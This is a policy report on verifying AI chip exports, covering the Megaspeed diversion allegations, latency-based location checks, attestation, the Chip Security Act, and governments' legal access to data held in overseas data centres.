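The case of Megaspeed is the best public test of these methods so far. The company split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia in under three years. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including American export controls. No court has ruled on whether it broke them, and much of what follows comes from news reports citing unnamed officials.

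In December 2025 Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips, the most advanced generation Nvidia was then selling. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details Nvidia shared with US officials. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises the investigation.

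Half of 136,000 is 68,000. One batch of about 17,500 arrived in November 2025, possibly after the visits, and excluding it leaves about 50,500. If "a few thousand" means as many as 8,000, more than 40,000 Blackwell chips were somewhere other than the halls Nvidia had seen.

The outstanding hardware may have been in storage. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number outstanding, so nobody outside Nvidia could check whether all of it was accounted for.

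Nvidia's public statements became slightly more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

A year later Bloomberg found two more problems, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector who relied on that count could have found every chip included in it and missed the other 50,000. Also, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. There could be an innocent reason, such as a tenant using another name, but Nvidia declined to comment.

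Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that site visits in Malaysia had produced no evidence to support the claims of diversion. When pressed, he said that some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation and that Megaspeed seemed to "not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Malaysiakini, *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped shipments to Megaspeed.

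That detail affects how much the visits can show. A financial auditor who can't inspect part of a company's inventory has to disclose the limitation, and may have to refuse to approve the accounts. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. If the boxes were the reason, Nvidia already knew of a gap in its inspections when it reassured the public that November. Huang was asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales, and said he didn't know the details, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

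Stanciuc also reports a different account of why the sales stopped. A person familiar with a 2026 call between Teter and a White House official told Bloomberg that Teter had blamed bad publicity around Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive.

The sales ban had limited effect at first. According to Malaysian trade records, the November 2025 batch contained at least 17,544 GB300 chips worth about $787 million. It arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia's partners build and sell most of the servers, so a ban works only if they all apply it too. Nvidia has since reportedly begun requiring cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring programme to get official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

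Even a perfect chip count would have addressed only part of the American government's concern. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented out computing power at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. This was generally lawful before the November 2026 rule, and an inspector would have found those chips where they were supposed to be.

### What the governments did about Megaspeed

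The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents carried out the joint end-use check with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

In describing the check, the Commerce and Justice Departments don't mention an address or a count of chips. Singaporean officers were present, which suggests that it took place in Singapore, but most of Megaspeed's operations are in Malaysia. When a reporter for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* visited the Singapore office later that year, only two employees were there. Agents can get a valuable interview and documents by visiting an office like that, but to find out whether 136,000 chips were in place, they would also have needed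 Malaysia's cooperation.

People disagree about what happened next. The New York Times reported that in August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

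The two departments' joint statement mentions the handover to Justice, presenting it as the next step after a successful check, but omits the emails and the pause. In both versions, Justice took the lead, and a criminal case would normally go there anyway. Neither version shows whether Nvidia's intervention delayed anything. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are examining this, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to testify on 17 December as agreed.

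The United States didn't blacklist companies in the Megaspeed group until 24 November 2026, seventeen months after the joint check, and the $787 million shipment reached Malaysia in the meantime. Whatever caused the delay, an inspection protects very little if the inspectors' government takes that long to act on it.

Prosecutors made the first public criminal allegations involving Megaspeed on 8 December 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, conspired with two men charged in March to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and concealed who the orders were for.

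Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), one of the other defendants is awaiting trial, and the department describes Shao and the third man as fugitives. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant, and the department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. The charges have not been tested in court, but if they are true, Nvidia's checks missed a diversion of chips.

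Serial numbers have already helped to trace some machines. On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai matched machines it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes a GB300 rack in a data centre linked to Alice Huang. The match shows where the servers went first, and investigators can now ask that customer what happened to them. But the match was possible only after someone had found the machines in China. If inspectors had held Gigabyte's list of serial numbers, they could have asked the customer to produce the servers within weeks of delivery.

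### Counting from public records

Researchers can find some missing chips without access to any data centre. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study in September 2026 that drew on Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate filings.

The researchers found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million.

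C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia had said in 2025 that the company was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The C4ADS conclusion is tentative and does not contradict Nvidia, but it suggests that the question was less settled than Nvidia implied.

The 50 shipments together were worth about 0.3% of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because the government records covered only six months and the researchers counted only chips named explicitly in a document. A seller or buyer who wanted to hide a purchase would avoid naming the chips.

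The study is therefore good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching institutions the United States wanted to exclude. It can't be used to estimate how many did, because the researchers couldn't know what share of purchases leaves a public record. To estimate that number, someone would have to draw a random sample from the serial numbers of all the chips sold in the region and try to locate the sampled chips. Nvidia and the server makers hold those serial numbers.

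## Technical proof of a chip's location and software

An inspector who reads a serial number has to trust the label it is printed on. An advanced chip that is running and online can also identify itself electronically whenever requested. Governments can use its responses to estimate roughly where the chip is, and customers can use them to check what software controls it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors first screen chips by serial number and then have a powered-on chip confirm its identity.

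### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning works badly for verifying a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The main alternative uses a "landmark" server, a trusted machine at a known address. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

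Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c·t/2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. For a round trip of 4 milliseconds, d is at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 km.

The chip is usually much closer than 600 km. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, which cuts the limit to 400 km. Cables also take detours, and network equipment and the chip itself need time to respond. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit even though the chip hasn't moved, so the formula gives only a maximum distance. A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a poor connection.

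Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. A 4-millisecond reply puts the chip within 600 km, which includes peninsular Malaysia but also Singapore and parts of Sumatra and southern Thailand. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point, so even a 12-millisecond reply, which puts the chip within 1,800 km, would rule out mainland China. The test is therefore much better at showing that a chip isn't in China than that it is still in the data centre named on its licence.

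Adding servers narrows the area, because each one limits the chip's location to a circle on the map and the chip must be where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented processors using public measurement points. With 30 points, the smallest circle around a machine in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, and the delays could not rule out Reykjavik. With almost 170 points, they placed one of Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 km of its declared data centre and rejected all eleven false locations they tested. The nearest point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip was at most 79 km from it. An older V100 chip was further from any measurement point, and they could only place it within 270 km.

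Those tests timed the connection to the host computer and did not require a signed reply from the chip. They are good evidence that the geometry works, but not that the whole system does. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide. A smaller network could focus on countries with a high risk of diversion.

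Cost estimates have risen but are still modest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate up to $1 million for the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million is under 2% of the value of the single shipment that Megaspeed received in November 2025.

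Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Feldgoise and two colleagues nevertheless warn in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. A determined owner can distort the measurements. A chip in a lorry or a warehouse can't respond, so the test would have revealed nothing about the boxes that Megaspeed reportedly did not want Nvidia to look at, except that some chips were not responding. A missing response is a reason to send an inspector, but it can also result from a power cut or a broken cable.

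### How a chip proves its identity and software

The delay test depends on knowing which chip replied. Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs, provides that knowledge in four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a unique secret key in the chip's hardware. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.
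2. When the chip starts, it calculates a short code, called a measurement, from its firmware and settings. Changing a single character of the firmware produces a different code.
3. A verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with its measurements, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the chipmaker hasn't withdrawn the certificate, and compares the measurements with those of approved software.

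If everything matches, this shows that the verifier is dealing with a particular genuine chip running a known version of the firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is, so a location system also needs the delay test.

Nvidia's signed measurements cover only the graphics processor's firmware and configuration, not the customer's program. To identify the program, the verifier also needs an attestation from the server's main processor, which measures what the customer loaded. Even then, a regulator would receive only a code, which it could match to a published program but not to a company's private training software unless the company had disclosed it.

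### Confidential computing and what it leaves to trust

Encryption routinely protects data in storage and in transit. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the operator's administrators could then copy it from memory. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in the main processor's memory and blocks the operator's software from reading data on the graphics processor.

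In an AI server, the customer's program runs in a protected area of the main processor, which sets up an encrypted link to the graphics processor. The customer asks both processors for attestations and sends the key that unlocks its data only if both pass. The operator can still see how long the work takes and how much electricity it uses, and can turn the machine off.

| Party | What it can check | What it must still trust |
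|---|---|---|
| Customer | That the processors are genuine and run approved firmware, before it sends any data | The makers of both processors, and the operator to keep the service running |
| Operator | That the chips it bought are genuine | The customer's account of work that the operator can't inspect |
| Exporting state | Which chips are online and, with a delay test, roughly where | The chipmaker's keys and records, and whoever runs the landmark servers |
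| Host government | The same, if it can send its own challenges | The chipmaker's firmware, and the foreign government with legal power over the chipmaker |

The protection is weaker against someone who owns the machine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) raises the possibility that a person with physical access could extract a chip's keys, and an operator has physical access for years. Confidential computing therefore protects a customer well against a curious employee or a hacker who breaks into the operator's network, but less well against a host state that can take a server to a laboratory.

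It also worsens a conflict between the parties, because the better the hardware hides a customer's work from the operator, the less the operator can tell the exporting state about that work.

### What is on sale and what is still a prototype

Nvidia has offered attestation and confidential computing on its data centre chips since the H100. Alpay and Alpay point out that customers still cannot access these functions on many rented processors.

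Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data centres could choose whether to use it at the time, and the company said it had no "kill switch" for turning chips off remotely (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*). In May 2026 it became generally available as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large numbers of chips (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). It uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

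On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The announced requirement doesn't cover other buyers, such as universities or the big American cloud companies. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

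Nvidia says the tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone is thought to have imported 136,000. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the people who hold those chips have no reason to install it.

Other methods are less mature. Researchers have built a basic version of the signed delay test for the H100, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Alpay and Alpay identified chips without a secret key, using tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads memory. The pattern of differences barely changed during six hours of heavy use. They used it to distinguish two chips of different models with complete accuracy, but a regulator would have to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model.

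| Tool | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing on Nvidia's data centre chips | Product |
| Fleet Intelligence | Product, optional for most buyers; compulsory use announced for non-US neoclouds |
| Signed delay test on the H100 | Prototype |
| Identifying chips by memory timing | Prototype, tested on a few rented chips |
| Landmark servers run by an independent body | Proposal |
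| Legal duty to verify that chips have not been diverted | Bill before Congress |

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether a legal requirement is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. "Infeasible" is hard to defend given Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool on customers, though "untested" is fairer because the announcement included no error rate or outside test results.

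### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026. By July, senators planned to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

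The US defence bill, which contained all three chip bills, was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Negotiators had released the agreed text the previous evening, and both chambers still had to hold final votes. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to approve the new export controls within days. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) also reports that the chip measures are in the bill.

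The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chips have gone to a prohibited destination. This duty would apply "to the maximum extent practicable". Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, and the Commerce Department would have to study further methods, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

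The committee's text of the Chip Security Act doesn't require location tracking, although supporters and opponents both describe it as a location-tracking law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader without legal training, quotes the definition and points out that periodic on-site audits would satisfy it. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also listed delay tests and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. If the final text keeps that choice of methods, the Commerce Department's later rules will matter more than the Act itself. If the department accepted certificates alone, it would be relying on much the same kind of promise as the AI Diffusion Rule did for favoured countries.

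CSET favours letting companies choose their own method at first, provided it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It judges that only physical inspections and delay tests currently meet all four conditions. After a trial period, it would let BIS decide whether to prescribe one method.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator that knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it. The bill's wording doesn't prevent the department from requiring visits at short notice.

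### Who benefits from the computing

Passing both kinds of test would show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server and is running approved firmware. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's local customers or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The delay and the firmware would be the same in both cases.

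Location tests don't show who is using a chip, which matters more since the November 2026 rule tied some licences to the customer's identity. The chips that Megaspeed reportedly rented to Alibaba would have passed both location tests and chip counts, so governments still need to check customers.

Attestation can't prove what a chip is being used for either. The same training program can produce a translation service or a tool for cyber-espionage, depending on the data the customer gives it. Whether a use is lawful also depends on facts outside the machine, such as whether the customer has ties to an army.

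### The dispute over back doors

In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the regulator's statement, which cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The statement didn't describe how such functions would work. Nvidia denied the accusation and summarised its policy as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

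The statement is weak evidence that the H20 contained a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a system. China also had a commercial reason to discourage its companies from buying American chips. But the fear behind the statement is reasonable, and governments friendlier to Washington could share it. Nvidia writes the firmware and is subject to American law, so a future US government could order it to add a restriction in an update. A country that runs its hospitals or tax office on those chips has to take that possibility seriously.

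The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function would give attackers a new way into the chips. Any added code that listens to a network carries some of this risk, but a function that only signs random numbers can be very small, which makes it easier to check.

Supporters reply that the Act rules out remote shut-off. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). This leaves chipmakers free to build a kill switch and Congress free to require one later. An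 outright ban would reassure foreign buyers more.

The risk of surveillance depends on the tool. A delay test sends out a signature and reveals a rough distance, but none of the data on the chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers much more, including data on chip performance, and a record of when thousands of chips were busy could reveal a customer's training schedule. The privacy argument for delay tests therefore doesn't apply to Fleet Intelligence unless Nvidia limits what it collects and who can see it.

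### Who holds the keys and runs the servers

At present the seller controls most of the evidence. Nvidia creates the keys, issues the certificates and runs the servers that measure the delays. As with its site visits, it has a reason to want to find no diversion. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the reporting system. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands.

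A host government might consider an organisation certified by BIS little more independent than Nvidia, so it could ask to run the servers jointly with the exporting state. Each government would place its own landmark servers in the region, both would receive every signed reply, and either could recalculate the distance to the chip. Neither could then falsify a result without the other's records contradicting it. A host such as Malaysia would also gain an up-to-date list of the chips that answered.

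The measurements by Alpay and Alpay show that shared evidence of this kind is practical. The researchers used a public network and recorded the identification numbers of their main tests, so anyone can retrieve the results and repeat the calculation without having to trust the researchers.

Open specifications would address the fear of hidden functions. If Nvidia published the format of every message its location software sends, and the chip signed the messages without encrypting them, the host's engineers could record the traffic leaving a data centre and confirm that it contained nothing else. They could also block any incoming command the specification didn't allow. To rule out a dormant function in the chip, outside experts would also have to examine the firmware and the circuit design, which chipmakers guard closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*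 (2025) estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years, partly because each side would need confidence that the other had not built in a back door.

Shared servers still leave a dependence on Nvidia's keys. That dependence would be smaller if the host or an independent body installed a second key when the chips arrived, or if the chips could be reliably identified by their memory timing.

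### Chips already in use

The committee's version of the Act requires a security mechanism only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip that reached Johor in 2025 and stays with the same owner would not need one. Hundreds of thousands of chips could remain exempt for as long as they keep working.

A firmware update could add location checks to many existing chips, because they already have the hardware to communicate with landmark servers. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that writing the update would not be much work for Nvidia. Getting owners to install it is harder. Some data centres also have no outside connection for security reasons, and CAIS Action Fund suggests using audits there instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a small secure processor that could be fitted next to existing chips. It might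 take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The chips would first have to be found through their owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers.

Sellers could encourage honest owners to install the update by making it a condition of repairs, technical support and the next order. Owners of diverted chips would mostly ignore it, but responses from honest owners would narrow the search to the chips that did not respond.

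## Legal limits on government access to data held abroad

Encryption can stop an operator from snooping on a customer's data, but a government can also order the operator to hand the data over. Depending on where the data is, where the operator has its headquarters and whose data it is, more than one government may have that power, and their laws can conflict.

### One set of records under three countries' laws

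Suppose a hospital in Munich hires an American cloud company to analyse 50,000 patients' scans with an AI model, and the company does the work in Abu Dhabi.

| Connection | Whose law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The patients and the hospital are in Germany | EU and German | The hospital and the company must protect the records, and may send them outside the EU only under certain conditions |
| The machines are in Abu Dhabi | Emirati | The authorities can order people at the site to produce data |
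| The company has its headquarters in the United States | American | The authorities can order the company to produce data it controls anywhere |

EU law lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the European Commission considers "adequate", and the Emirates isn't one of them. The hospital would probably use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved in advance, but it would have to check whether Emirati law would prevent them from protecting the data, because a contract can't bind the Emirati police. The Emirates' 2021 data protection law adds little protection because it exempts government bodies and data held by the security and judicial authorities.

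If an American prosecutor obtains a warrant for one patient's scans and the company refuses to comply, a US court can hold it in contempt. But under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the company needs another ground in EU law for handing over the scans. If it hands them over without one, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, so it may have to break either US or EU law.

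The hospital could encrypt the scans and keep the keys. A provider can't hand over readable copies of data it can't decrypt, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out about messages and backups. For AI analysis, the hospital would also need confidential computing to hide the scans from the company while they are being analyzed.

### What the CLOUD Act compels

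In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't apply to them. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). A cloud or communications provider under US jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad.

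The Act didn't lower the standard of proof. To read an account's contents, investigators still usually need a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for basic account records.

Who controls the data matters more than who owns the building. An American company that rents space from an Emirati landlord controls its customers' files if its own staff can retrieve them. For an Emirati operator such as G42, US jurisdiction depends on how much business it does in the United States. That would change if G42 became an American company, as it reportedly plans to do. Becoming American might reassure the US government about the chips, but it would also expose G42's customers' data to American warrants.

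The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a US court to cancel or narrow an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor a US resident, and that obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The judge weighs the interests of both countries. Neither Germany nor the Emirates has such an agreement, so the company in the Munich example couldn't use this procedure. It could still appeal to comity, the older principle that courts should respect other countries' laws, but American judges have often ordered disclosure anyway.

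The US agreements with the United Kingdom, in force since October 2022, and Australia, in force since January 2024, let investigators in serious criminal cases send orders directly to the other country's companies. British orders can target people elsewhere, including in the Gulf, but not Americans or anyone in the United States. An American provider can answer these orders wherever it stores the data. Britain must normally notify the country where the target is, unless this would harm an investigation or national security.

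The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that British authorities had sent American companies 20,142 requests in the first two years of the US-UK data access agreement, nearly all for live interception. American authorities had sent British companies 63. The imbalance is unsurprising because so many Britons use American services. The figures don't include how often companies objected or how many bystanders' messages investigators collected. A similar two-way count for the Australian agreement is hard to find.

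Companies' own figures are more reassuring for business customers. Amazon's cloud division has said that, since it began reporting the statistic in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. But these figures cover only past disclosures. Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

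These statements are better evidence about criminal cases than about intelligence, because US law lets companies publish the number of intelligence orders they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0–499, and only after a delay.

### How American intelligence agencies reach foreign data

The main law governing intelligence access has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a special court approved the procedures once a year but not the individual targets. The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

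Agencies select targets by details such as phone numbers and email addresses, so a collection of hospital scans is not an obvious target. But a minister's medical records could well interest an intelligence service, and foreign governments are one of the permitted subjects, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an American watchdog for counter-terrorism and surveillance programmes.

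This law is particularly relevant to data centre operators because in 2024 Congress widened its definition of a provider to include companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a change that press reports linked to data centres. PCLOB's staff accept the government's account that it has made only limited use of the wider definition.

It is less clear that Section 702 applies to records that never leave Abu Dhabi, because the Congressional Research Service describes it as domestic surveillance aimed at people abroad. U.S. agencies can also collect data outside the United States without a provider's help under a 1981 presidential order.

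### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The European Commission declared US data protection adequate in July 2023 for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Members promise to follow a set of privacy principles, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

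President Biden set limits on intelligence access in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. Agencies may collect communications only for purposes listed in the order, and the collection must be necessary and proportionate. They may not collect them to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. PCLOB (2025) notes that these limits protect everyone, regardless of nationality or place of residence.

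The order also created a way to complain:

1. A person complains to their national data protection authority, which checks the complaint and forwards it. They don't have to prove that an agency collected their data.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence, investigates and can order a remedy, such as deletion.
3. The complainant or an intelligence agency can ask for a review by the Data Protection Review Court, which the US Department of Justice set up by regulation.
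4. Three judges from outside the government examine the classified file, and a special advocate argues for the complainant. Their decision binds the agencies.

The complainant receives only a standard reply that the review either found no violation or found one and ordered a remedy. The complainant doesn't learn which of these happened, or whether there was any surveillance at all.

The complaint route also has a gap for data centres in third countries. Under the order, a complaint must concern data sent to the United States from a "qualifying state". The attorney general has given that status to the EU and its close neighbours, including the UK and Switzerland. The complaint form from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, refers to the order's definition (EDPB (2026)). Scans sent directly from Munich to Abu Dhabi do not seem to meet that definition, even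 if an American agency obtained them there.

The mechanism has hardly been used, so there is little evidence of how well it works. The officer had received no qualifying complaints by 5 November 2024, according to DataGuidance. A year later, when the mechanism had been open for 28 months, there was one, still undecided, so PCLOB could not certify that the mechanism was working properly. The Commission's first review in 2024 had found "all the constitutive elements of the framework" in place (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*), but that does not show that the court helps anyone.

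The lack of complaints is weak evidence that intelligence agencies follow the rules, because people rarely find out that an agency has read their data. EU regulators saw a similar problem with companies. In their report on the framework's first year, they took the very low number of eligible complaints as a sign that authorities needed to check companies proactively (EDPB, 2024).

### Two annulled agreements and a third under appeal

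The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down both earlier arrangements for sending data to the United States, Safe Harbour in October 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020. According to Computer Weekly, the court rejected Privacy Shield because it gave Europeans no adequate redress when American intelligence services collected their data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought both cases.

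Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the current framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the General Court, one level below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. The General Court assessed the review court's independence by the safeguards protecting its judges rather than by whether Congress had created it, and held that judicial review after bulk collection could be enough.

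That ruling is the best evidence in the framework's favour, but the General Court assessed the law as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump returned to office. Latombe's appeal was still pending in November 2026. Microsoft has permission to support the Commission in the case (ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026)), which suggests that American cloud companies have a lot at stake.

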